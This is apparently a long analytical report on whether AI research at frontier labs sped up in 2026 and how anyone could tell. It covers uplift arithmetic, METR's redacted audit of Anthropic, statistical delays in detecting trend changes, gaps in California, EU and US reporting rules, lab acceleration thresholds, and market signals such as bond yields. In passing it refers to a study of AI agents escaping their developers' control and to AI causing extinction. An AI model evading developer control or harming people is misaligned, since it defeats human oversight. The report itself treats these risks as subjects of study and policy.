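algorithmic speed-up = √(labour × experiment compute)

Both quantities on the right are multiples of what they would otherwise have been. If experiment compute grows as usual, labour must be multiplied by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 requires 4 times the labour and a speed-up of 3 requires 9 times.

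Cotra then argues that the figure must be higher by now. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. This raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times, though Cotra stresses that it could be substantially more or less. The effect is more like giving each researcher ten days of working time for every day that passes than turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people working together waste a lot of time on coordination.

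The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiment compute matter equally. The table shows how much labour the same calculation requires if labour has more or less weight.

| Algorithmic speed-up | Labour has 30% of the weight | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 times | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 2.5 | 21 times | 6.3 times | 3.7 times |
| 3 | 39 times | 9 times | 4.8 times |

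If experiments are the main bottleneck, the required uplift is so large that it is hard to believe. Either AI has transformed research far more than most measures suggest, or one of the assumptions is wrong. For instance, experiment compute could have grown faster than usual. If a company had twice the experiment compute it would normally have had, a threefold algorithmic speed-up would require 4.5 times the labour instead of 9. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out this faster growth, because a company can move computing power from other uses to experiments.

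The starting point matters just as much. With equal weights and METR's all-developer estimate of 1.4 instead of a doubling, the required labour falls to between 2.6 and 3.2 times, close to the uplift Kwa inferred from code output. Conversely, Kwa's uplift of 2.83 would produce an overall speed-up of about 1.3 to 1.5. His estimate was for the second quarter of the year and excluded any help with work other than coding, so the gap between him and Cotra could partly reflect later improvements in AI.

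Another part of the gap arises because Kwa and Cotra mean different things by a doubling. Kwa, using a formula from Greenblatt, calculates that an uplift of about 3.5 would double the speed of R&D. Cotra asks about a doubling of overall capability growth, including the part that comes from more training compute. That is harder because researchers have to make up for the contribution from compute, which has not sped up. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration also refers to a doubling, so the definition matters in practice.

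Cotra finds it striking that an uplift of 10 is so close to the 12 that Anthropic's employees reported. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because people in METR's larger survey reported gains in speed well above their gains in value, and other reasonable assumptions could easily have led the calculation to 4 or 20. The calculation is more reliable as evidence that a modest overall speed-up can require a large change in how researchers work.

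### Google's steady index

The twelvefold speed that Anthropic's staff reported, the eightfold code output and the 1.9-fold growth of the index could all be accurate, because they measure different things. The difference between Anthropic's and Google's results is harder to explain that way, since both companies looked at how fast a capability index was rising.

In October 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for one of its leading models, found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The model scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organizational investment.

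Google's researchers were using AI. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) cites figures from the safety report showing that AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code. Between April and September, the share of code changes in which AI did most of the work rose from about 44% to 91%. But people still had to guide or contribute to around 88% of changes, which may be one reason so much AI-written code did not show up as faster progress.

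Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, said in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement had contributed a great deal to the lab's recent gains. This seems to contradict the safety report, but the difference may be mostly in definitions.

Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is far looser than Anthropic's definition, which rules out human help. AI can also contribute a lot to progress without making it faster. Suppose researchers used to raise an index by 10 points a year. New ideas have become harder to find, so researchers alone would now raise it by only 7, and AI adds the other 3. AI then accounts for 30% of the progress, but the index rises no faster than before.

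The remark also came with talk of a faster launch schedule. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster. Progress may have sped up after the safety report. Without newer index figures from Google, though, an interview is weaker evidence than the report's measurements.

Google's steady index and Anthropic's faster one may both be right, since the two companies use different models for their research and may organize the work differently. Anthropic's slow stretch before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the contrast. A finding of "no significant speed-up" still leaves room for a small one, since METR's interval for Anthropic was wide enough to suggest that an index might not reveal a speed-up of 1.2 times. Finding out whether the companies really differ would require scoring the unreleased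 models of both on the same index over the same period.

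## Delay, secrecy and disputed thresholds in the evidence on AI

Anthropic's models began to improve faster in about October 2025. METR's estimate of the speed-up was published thirteen months later, without most of its supporting evidence. By then, people were arguing about whether the company had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy.

### Where the thirteen months went

| Date | Event |
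|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's capability index starts to rise faster |
| July 15, 2026 | Cut-off date for the company's second risk report |
| August 12 | METR's staff start work at Anthropic |
| August 14 | Anthropic publishes the risk report |
| October 29 | METR's staff finish |
| November 5 | METR publishes its assessment |

METR spent eleven weeks on the audit and published it a week later, which is not slow for this kind of work. The longest delay came before METR arrived, while about ten months of data accumulated inside the company.

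Some of that wait was unavoidable. In spring 2026, Todd thought it was too early to tell from public data (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, 2026). One measure he looked at was the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total's growth rate would have increased even if neither company's did.

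Anthropic's reporting also lags. The risk report it published on August 14 covered the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarks that a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier. If progress is now twice as fast, a one-month-old report leaves out as much of it as a two-month-old report used to. METR's review of the section on automated research appeared on November 5, sixteen weeks after the cut-off.

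The company did publish a rough figure in between. Mowshowitz notes that in late September it put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card, or safety document, that it published with its new Opus 5.5 model.

### How long a faster trend takes to show

Suppose a company's capability index has been rising by 15 points a year, and the rate suddenly increases to 29 points a year, close to the 1.9-fold increase METR reported. The company finishes a new model every two months. The models' scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, because some models turn out better than others and benchmarks are imprecise.

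In an unrealistically easy case, an analyst knows the date of the switch, the level of the index on that date and the old rate of growth. She only has to decide whether the new models lie on the old line or on a steeper one.

The two lines move apart by 14 points a year. After two months, the gap is 2.3 points, which is less than the normal scatter, so the first new model tells her very little. She therefore combines all the releases so far to estimate the change in slope. The standard error of that estimate is

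standard error = 3 / √(t₁² + t₂² + … + tₙ²)

where each t is the time of a release, in years since the switch. Later releases count for more because the lines are further apart by then. At the usual 95% level, the estimated change must be at least 1.96 times its standard error.

| Release | Months since the switch | Gap between the lines | Standard error | 14 ÷ standard error | Chance of passing the test |
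|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2.3 points | 18.0 | 0.8 | 12% |
| Second | 4 | 4.7 points | 8.0 | 1.7 | 41% |
| Third | 6 | 7.0 points | 4.8 | 2.9 | 83% |
| Fourth | 8 | 9.3 points | 3.3 | 4.3 | 99% |

The test typically first distinguishes the two slopes at the third release, six months after the switch. By then the index has risen 14.5 points, nearly a year's progress at the old rate. The test still has about a one-in-six chance of missing the change.

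Real analysts know less than the one in this example, who already knows the old trend and the date of the switch. If she had to estimate the old trend from ten earlier models, also released two months apart, she would typically need to wait for the fourth release to detect the switch. If she also had to find the date of the switch, she would need a stricter test, because anyone who tries enough dates will eventually find one where the trend seems to change, even if it hasn't.

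Economists looking for bank runs could require a move of five standard deviations and still identify runs on the day they happened. A large enough jump in AI progress would also be detected quickly. If the index's growth rose from 15 points a year to 75, the first release would be about 10 points above the old trend line, and the analyst would probably notice at once. The long delay applies to moderate accelerations, such as a doubling.

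Detecting a faster trend also does not show what caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits several curves to past data and checks which best predicts results held back from the fit. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The apparent cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, so an official who took the acceleration as a sign of AI research automation would probably have been wrong.

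### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR had unusually good access for an outside group. Besides internal data and interviews, its staff got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares such evaluators to resident bank examiners in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Anthropic could still turn down individual requests. According to Bot Mutiny, it dropped a planned check partway through, which would have covered how it split its computing power between safety and improving capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question.

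METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the text. Anthropic removed key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of what was slowing research down, and forecasts. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings. Readers could therefore tell that important evidence was missing, but had to trust METR about what that evidence showed.

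Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The reason is plausible, because a detailed account of why research has sped up could help a competitor speed up its own. But the company chose the redactions, and outsiders cannot check whether it removed only what would help competitors. Publishing everything might not have settled the argument, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

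METR's other reviews of Anthropic in the same months had different terms. The first review below is METR (2026), and the second is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

| Subject and date of publication | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 1 | Mainly 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, plus a few tests over ten business days | Could review and edit it before METR signed off |
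| Risk of misaligned models, October 20 | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| Speed-up of AI research, November 5 | Internal data and staff interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

The terms became more favorable to METR, yet the review with the best access lost the most evidence to redactions. This makes some sense, because only secrets that METR had seen could be redacted. Redactions had also mattered little earlier in the year, when METR studied four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That report was about AI agents escaping their developers' control, and evidence on that subject is probably less useful to a competitor than evidence on how to do research faster.

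METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it depends on AI companies for access. It acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect that access. Chan and Huamani point out that most of what the public knows about AI and its risks comes from the companies.

### Why public models show less of the speed-up

Part of the case for a lasting speed-up rests on Anthropic's unreleased models, so outsiders have fewer data points to judge it by. In the example above, suppose the company releases only every second model. The public then sees new results after four months and eight months. The four-month result alone is not enough to tell the slopes apart, so the public typically has to wait eight months instead of six. If the company also uses each model internally for three months before releasing it, the wait becomes eleven months.

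In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that it did not plan to release. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, which is about one month's progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic did not try to give Model 2 a wide range of skills because it was meant for internal work.

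If that is right, a general index can understate progress in the skills that speed up AI research. Outsiders cannot correct for this by running their own tests. For example, the tests that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November covered only public models.

### What governments can demand to see

Bank data are often just as secret, but a bank has to let its examiners see its books, and it cannot redact the figures that show how much money it has left. METR, by contrast, is a private nonprofit that saw the confidential evidence for its assessment by invitation and had no power to order Anthropic to do anything.

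Both kinds of secrecy may be justified. A list of banks losing deposits could cause more withdrawals, and a list of research methods could help other AI companies speed up. But these are reasons to keep the information from the public or competitors, not good reasons to keep it from a government that can protect confidential material.

California's reporting rules come closest to covering the right companies and models. SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, covers the risks of models that a company uses only internally. The largest developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

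Faster research is not a safety incident under the law, and the regular summary covers catastrophic risk, not the pace of progress. In July 2026, a company in Anthropic's position could have honestly told California that catastrophic risk was low, and METR agreed with that judgment. The state could have received such a summary without learning that the pace of progress had roughly doubled.

SB 53 also defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them. That could become a problem if AI research automation mainly produces better algorithms, because companies could build more capable models without using more computing power.

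The European Union has stronger powers under its AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of the most capable general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model by the time they release it in Europe, and to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Their safety frameworks must also estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. These estimates are closer to an early warning than anything in the California law.

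But these duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the European market. The Act's preamble exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that this exemption covers a model like Model 2. The Commission could reply that a model that helps build the next commercial product is essential to it. Until someone settles that question, the EU has the least power over internal models, which would matter most in a research speed-up.

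The US federal arrangement also depends on releases. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework has become a licensing system in practice, so companies may have less freedom to refuse than the word "voluntary" implies. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell how much officials see. If officials only see models that are about to come out, they may learn what a new model can do without learning how fast the company is developing the next one.

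Congress could subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence, as Mowshowitz recommends. That might produce a very good account of 2026, but it would be a slow way to follow a trend that changes every few months. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can request new figures at any time without holding a hearing.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

A threshold agreed in advance could make up for some of these problems. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains such a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra describes a two-part test:

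- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

A threshold of this kind is useful because AI could greatly speed up research long before it can do all the research itself. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR criticized the company for overlooking that possibility.

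The first difficulty is choosing which past rate to compare with current progress. Suppose an index used to rise by 15 points a year on average, but by 18 points in its best year. Twice the average is 30 points, while twice the best sustained rate is 36. A company whose index now rises by 29 points a year is close to the first figure but well short of the second. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the overall trend from March 2024 to October 2025, which may not have been the company's fastest sustained rate.

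The second part of the test requires judging what would have happened without AI. Suppose progress has doubled, but AI caused only four-fifths of the increase. A strict reader could say that AI has raised the pace by a factor of 1.8, so Anthropic has not crossed the threshold. A more natural reading is that Anthropic has crossed it, because "plausibly" sets a fairly low standard of proof.

In August, the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes this as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. A comparison with past speed can give a different figure, because new ideas get harder to find. For example, if an index of progress used to rise 15 points a year and would now rise only 12 without AI, a rise of 29 points with AI would be 2.4 times the rate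 without AI but only 1.9 times the past rate.

METR also read the private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was slightly below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

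The public wording was misleading because the uncertainty was much larger than the distance between 1.97 and the threshold of 2. I would not call it false, since 1.97 is less than 2. But if a thermometer can be wrong by five degrees and shows 99°C, it is unhelpful to report only that the water has not boiled.

On November 2, Anthropic added a statement to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that the company had not found that any current model crossed the threshold and was still evaluating the data. On November 5, METR published its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed it by mid-July. Cotra went further on November 6, writing that the company seemed to have crossed it already.

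Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. It did not think the model had met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The next day, it amended its prospectus again to state that the company had now met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two positions are compatible. The system card covers a single model, while the prospectus covers the company's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

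In eight days, Anthropic went from saying it "may imminently meet" the threshold to saying it had met it. The company probably finished interpreting evidence it already had, since nothing suggests that its research changed dramatically in that time. The announcement does not settle whether progress had really doubled by July, because the policy allows Anthropic to count progress it only expects.

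The signal is now harder to dispute because anyone can cite the company's own statement that it has crossed the line. The clearest statement came in a prospectus. Securities law requires a company that sells shares to tell investors about important risks, and the company can face lawsuits if it misleads them. Through these rules, which are meant to protect investors, the public got a more up-to-date answer than the one in the risk report.

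The threshold could still change. Anthropic (2026) lists three versions of its policy that took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains changes including an updated threshold for automated research. There can be good reasons to update a threshold. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests had become too easy for its models, so any threshold based on those tests would have stopped being useful.

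Frequent revisions nevertheless weaken a threshold as a trigger. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a line but seems harmless, AI companies will change the line or find another way to ignore it. He also expects them to act on a model that seems dangerous even if it has not crossed one. These decisions may be sensible, but they depend on the company's judgment rather than the threshold, so an official cannot know in advance what the company will do.

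### OpenAI's thresholds

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer assigned to each of them would have in 2024. OpenAI must then have stronger security in place.

The "Critical" level is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognize it by either of two signs. One is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The other is several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed, with a generation's worth of improvement taking, for example, four weeks instead of twenty. At that level, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had defined adequate safeguards.

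The High level has no numerical threshold, so whether a system meets it depends heavily on what people think a mid-career engineer contributes. Reasonable people could disagree about whether OpenAI's automated "research intern" qualifies. An intern sounds less useful than an experienced engineer, but one that works around the clock and can run in many copies might be more useful.

The speed test for the Critical level is clearer, but it is slow by design. It requires three months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, so the company would make 15 months' worth of progress before meeting it. This requirement protects against false alarms from one lucky model, but it would be a poor trigger for an emergency response. The other test for Critical could be met sooner, although people would have to agree on what makes an AI agent better than a research scientist.

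Anthropic's threshold of twice the earlier pace is much lower than OpenAI's fivefold speed test. The same rate of progress could therefore count as dramatic acceleration at Anthropic but fall well short of OpenAI's critical level. A government that relied on both thresholds would first have to work out how they compare.

Silicon Valley Bank could not pay its depositors, so California's bank regulator could close it without deciding what pace of withdrawals was normal or how much of the shortfall was due to social media.

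## Whether any market price registers AI acceleration

In a banking crisis, officials can learn a lot from public market prices. If AI were about to transform or destroy the economy, investors would have a great deal of money at stake, so some price ought to move. Economists have mostly looked for that movement in interest rates.

### Why fast growth and extinction should both raise interest rates

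A real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real rates should rise sharply if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. In either case people have less reason to save, because they expect to be much richer soon or not to live to spend their savings. If fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer more interest.

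Take a household that spends $100,000 this year and expects to spend $102,000 next year. An extra dollar is worth less to the household the more it already spends, so suppose the value of a dollar is 1 divided by total spending. Lending a dollar now costs the household 1/100,000. Next year it gets back 1 + r dollars, each worth 1/102,000, but only if it is still alive to spend them. It has no reason to lend either more or less when the cost equals the benefit:

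1/c₀ = β × s × (1 + r)/c₁

Here c₀ and c₁ are this year's and next year's spending, s is the chance of surviving the year, and β is how much the household values next year compared with this one, say 0.99. Economists call this an Euler equation. Solving for the interest rate gives

1 + r = (c₁/c₀) / (β × s)

| What the household expects | Chance of survival | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending grows 2% | 100% | 3.0% |
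| Spending grows 30% | 100% | 31.3% |
| Spending grows 2% | 90% | 14.5% |
| Even odds of spending 30% more or 20% less | 100% | About 0% |

The last row is an important exception. Spending grows by 5% on average, which would imply an interest rate of about 6% if that growth were certain. But the household values an extra dollar most if it ends up poorer, so it saves as a precaution and accepts almost no interest. Someone who thinks AI might either raise their income or take their job is in roughly this position.

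In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied the same reasoning to 30-year rates. Given a 2022 forecast by Cotra of about a 45% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2043, their model put the 30-year real rate at 5.9%. The rate would be 2.8% if nobody expected such AI. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points. They concluded that investors either did not expect transformative AI soon or were badly wrong.

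Their best evidence for the link between real interest rates and growth comes from inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When real rates were higher, growth over the next 10 to 20 years also tended to be higher. The data cover only a few decades, though, and include nothing close to 30% growth.

Low rates also do not show that investors have studied AI carefully and dismissed it. Risk prices were calm before the 2007 crisis too. In March 2026, on the Mercatus Center podcast episode *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates.

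Even a large rise in long-term interest rates would be hard to interpret. In the model by Chow and colleagues, changing the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% raises the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, so an official could not tell from the rate whether investors expected abundance or extinction. Rates also rise for ordinary reasons. The yield on ten-year US government bonds (Treasuries) reached 5.1% on November 12, 2026, but Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026) reports that traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates and that oil prices had jumped. *The next financial crisis could spiral into mutual destruction* (Brunnermeier and Landau, 2026) explains that heavy government borrowing also pushes up long-term rates.

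### What bond yields did when new models came out

Changes in interest rates around AI news should be easier to interpret than the level of rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tracks US government bond yields from 30 trading days before to 30 trading days after major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025.

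Yields fell for about six weeks, by an average of more than 10 basis points for some bonds. The decline often began before the release, which is plausible because outside experts sometimes get early access.

To check whether this was luck, the two economists drew 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number of releases in each year the same, and repeated the analysis. The fall in ten-year yields within 15 trading days of a release was larger than in almost all of the random sets. Allowing for the number of bonds they tested, chance would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time. For the 30-day window the figure was 13%, so the evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. A second test, which kept the release dates and shifted the bond data in time, gave 8% for the 15-day window and 15% for the 30-day window.

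They also divided the releases into good and bad news about the speed of AI progress, using Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. The typical forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group, and yields showed no significant change in the second. This pattern is the best reason to think the result is related to AI.

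One release date was March 14, 2023, just after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when other events could also have moved bond yields. Removing any single date changed the results little, but removing certain sets of two or three made them statistically insignificant, though their direction stayed the same.

Yields fell on good news about AI, although the simplest theory predicts a rise. Under that theory, the average release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that would take almost 1.5 points off expected growth. It is hard to believe that AI progress made investors that much gloomier about growth, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations.

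AI could speed up growth and still lower safe interest rates if the gains go to people who own shares, while the people who set the price of safe bonds worry about their wages. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has modeled this. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. A year earlier, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) used a different model to argue that expectations of transformative AI could push rates up significantly. Two reasonable models by the same economist give opposite results, so a change in rates cannot settle an argument between officials about whether AI is accelerating.

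Another possibility is that AI makes rich people richer and they save much of the gain, which increases demand for bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer a third explanation, that faster growth improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. That would explain the fall in yields, but it should also have lowered the cost of insuring against a US government default, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that cost.

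The type of model may also matter. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, built on an earlier version of their work and found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Investors might therefore be reacting to who will profit from AI as much as to how fast it is improving.

The study is decent evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but the effect is far too small to serve as a signal for officials. The ten-year yield rose by 12 basis points between its close on November 10, 2026, and November 12, with a holiday in between. That is about as large as the average effect that Andrews and Farboodi needed 30 releases to detect. Releases have also become so frequent that their windows overlap, with an average trading day in 2025 falling within nearly four windows.

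### Share prices and the problem of direction

When a bank gets into trouble, its shares fall, and its shareholders and customers want someone to help. Faster AI research could instead raise an AI company's share price as the danger grows, because the company may earn more if it can build better models sooner. A rising share price would not prompt calls for a government rescue.

A high share price therefore doesn't measure danger either. Chow and colleagues point out that high share prices for chipmakers or AI developers can only reflect hopes for AI outcomes that people survive. Even good news can lower a share price if it raises interest rates. Suppose a share will pay a single $100 in ten years. At a real interest rate of 3%, it is worth about $74 today. If AI doubles the expected payment to $200 but the rate rises to 12%, the share is worth only about $64.

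Fear might also push up the price of AI shares, because investors who are afraid of losing their jobs to AI may buy the same shares as investors who are excited about it. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model in which ordinary investors buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income to AI. AI agents developed the model from Chen's outline. With a 1% chance each year of a sudden leap that displaces these investors, AI shares in the model cost about twice as much relative to their dividends as other shares do. A higher chance of extinction makes this premium smaller, because insurance is no use to people who do not survive.

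Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several of the leading AI developers use, moved little around AI model releases. A company's share price can also move for reasons specific to that company. Nvidia's shares fell as much as 14% on the morning of November 12, 2026, because its chief executive had resigned, while shares in its competitor AMD rose almost 6% that day.

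### Why nobody can collect on a bet that everyone dies

If a contract paid $1,000 in the event that humanity went extinct before 2030, the seller would never have to pay because no buyer would be alive to collect. The contract should cost nothing whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%, so its price would contain no information about the danger.

The same problem affects ordinary assets. Suppose a share will make a single payment of $300 next year and a bond a single payment of $100, and both payments are certain as long as anyone is alive to receive them. If the chance of that falls from 100% to 90%, both assets are worth 10% less relative to money spent now, but the share is still worth three times as much as the bond. Extinction risk could therefore affect the interest rate in this example without changing the share's price relative to the bond's.

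A person who expects extinction can still gain by borrowing, even if no other investor ever agrees with them. Chow and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of being extinct next year and borrows $10 at no interest. That person expects to repay only $5 on average, because they think there is a 50% chance that nobody will be left to repay. They would want to keep borrowing until the interest rate reached 100%. But lenders limit how much one person can borrow, so a few worried people are unlikely to move a country's interest rate.

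Professional investors could instead bet that bond prices will fall. If long-term yields rise by three percentage points, a fund of very long-term bonds might lose 60% of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would make a lot of money. But these investors would need others to change their minds while there was still time to spend the profit, and prices might never adjust if an AI system killed everyone overnight.

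Chow and colleagues think this objection requires both a very sudden catastrophe and a lot of doubt about how well markets work. That seems too strong, because a bet can fail for more ordinary reasons, such as yields falling before they rise and the investor running out of money. Bets on rising yields around the model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied would have lost money on average.

Some evidence suggests that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where a new AIDS treatment lengthened people's expected lives and led them to save more, and studies in which people who thought nuclear war more likely during the Cold War saved less. However, a disaster that people expect to survive could lower interest rates, since they have good reason to save for the hard times. An engineered pandemic that killed millions would clearly be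 an AI emergency, but fear of one might lower interest rates, while fear of extinction would raise them.

### Software shares, computing prices and forecasts

In early 2026, shares in software companies fell so far that investors called it the "SaaSapocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent by subscription. Investors worried that AI would do the work companies had been paying for this software to do. The fall came after Anthropic's models began to improve faster in October 2025 but months before METR published its assessment, so it could look like an early signal of acceleration.

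It mostly reflected fear of displacement. A software company loses customers once AI can do a certain job well enough, even if AI has been improving at the same steady pace for years. Investors had to judge what AI products could replace, which didn't require knowing how fast research was moving.

The damage did spread to private credit funds, which lend to companies outside the banking system, and there it looked more like a bank run. Brunnermeier and Landau report that investors asked to withdraw $22 billion from these funds in the second quarter of 2026. Blue Owl, a fund manager that had lent heavily to software companies, was at the centre of the withdrawals. Some funds restricted them. A financial regulator would recognise this signal immediately, but the remedies for it would help lenders and do nothing about an AI company's training runs.

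The price of renting computing power should be more closely connected to research. If an AI system can do more valuable work on each chip, companies should be willing to pay more for it. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, cost about $2 an hour to rent and could run around ten AI workers. Todd argued that if those workers became as capable as people, the rental price could rise towards a typical US office wage of about $50 an hour.

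Rental prices had been falling by about 30% a year as chips improved, but they rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. On the old trend they would have fallen by 11% over those months, so the price was about 46% above that trend, a big change that outsiders could see.

The rental price of chips probably rose because of demand for AI in general. Todd notes that Anthropic's coding tools could do an hour-long task for about $0.30 when a person would charge $30, which gave customers a strong reason to use them more. The rental price would rise whether the extra demand came from customers or from researchers. An AI company could also speed up its research without renting anything, by moving its own chips from serving customers to running experiments.

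Forecasts measure expectations of AI progress directly, so they avoid some of these problems. But Metaculus users do not bet money, and Andrews and Farboodi expect Metaculus forecasts to move more slowly than market prices. The main question they used also requires a single AI system to have general robotic abilities and pass tests of conversation and knowledge. The forecast might hardly change if a company automated much of its software research without bringing capable robots much closer.

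Another Metaculus question is whether human-level AI will exist before 2040. The combined forecast has been above 95% since autumn 2023, so it has almost no room to rise, however much faster AI improves. A question about the time between weak general AI and superintelligence is more relevant, but it had only a few hundred participants in June 2026.

A prediction market in which people bet real money could give traders a better reason to be accurate. For example, a contract could pay out if a company announced that it had automated a certain kind of research. Its price would track expected research progress more closely than software shares do. But such a market could not price the risk of human extinction, because no one would be left to pay the winners. Most traders would also have to rely on the same delayed and redacted evidence as everyone else.

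### November 5, 2026

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on a Thursday when AI shares were already in the news. The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy US stock index, fell about 5%, and the Dow fell more than 1,800 points, according to *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (Compton, 2026). Chip and technology shares fell most.

Compton attributes the fall in AI shares to investors' fear of new rules for AI and data centers after Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections. Kazin (2026), in *Nasdaq higher as chip stocks attempt to recover from brutal losses*, gives the same explanation the next morning, when prices rose again. If this explanation is right, the shares fell because investors thought the government might act, and the danger from AI had little to do with it. The fall would then not be the market signal that AI has supposedly lacked.

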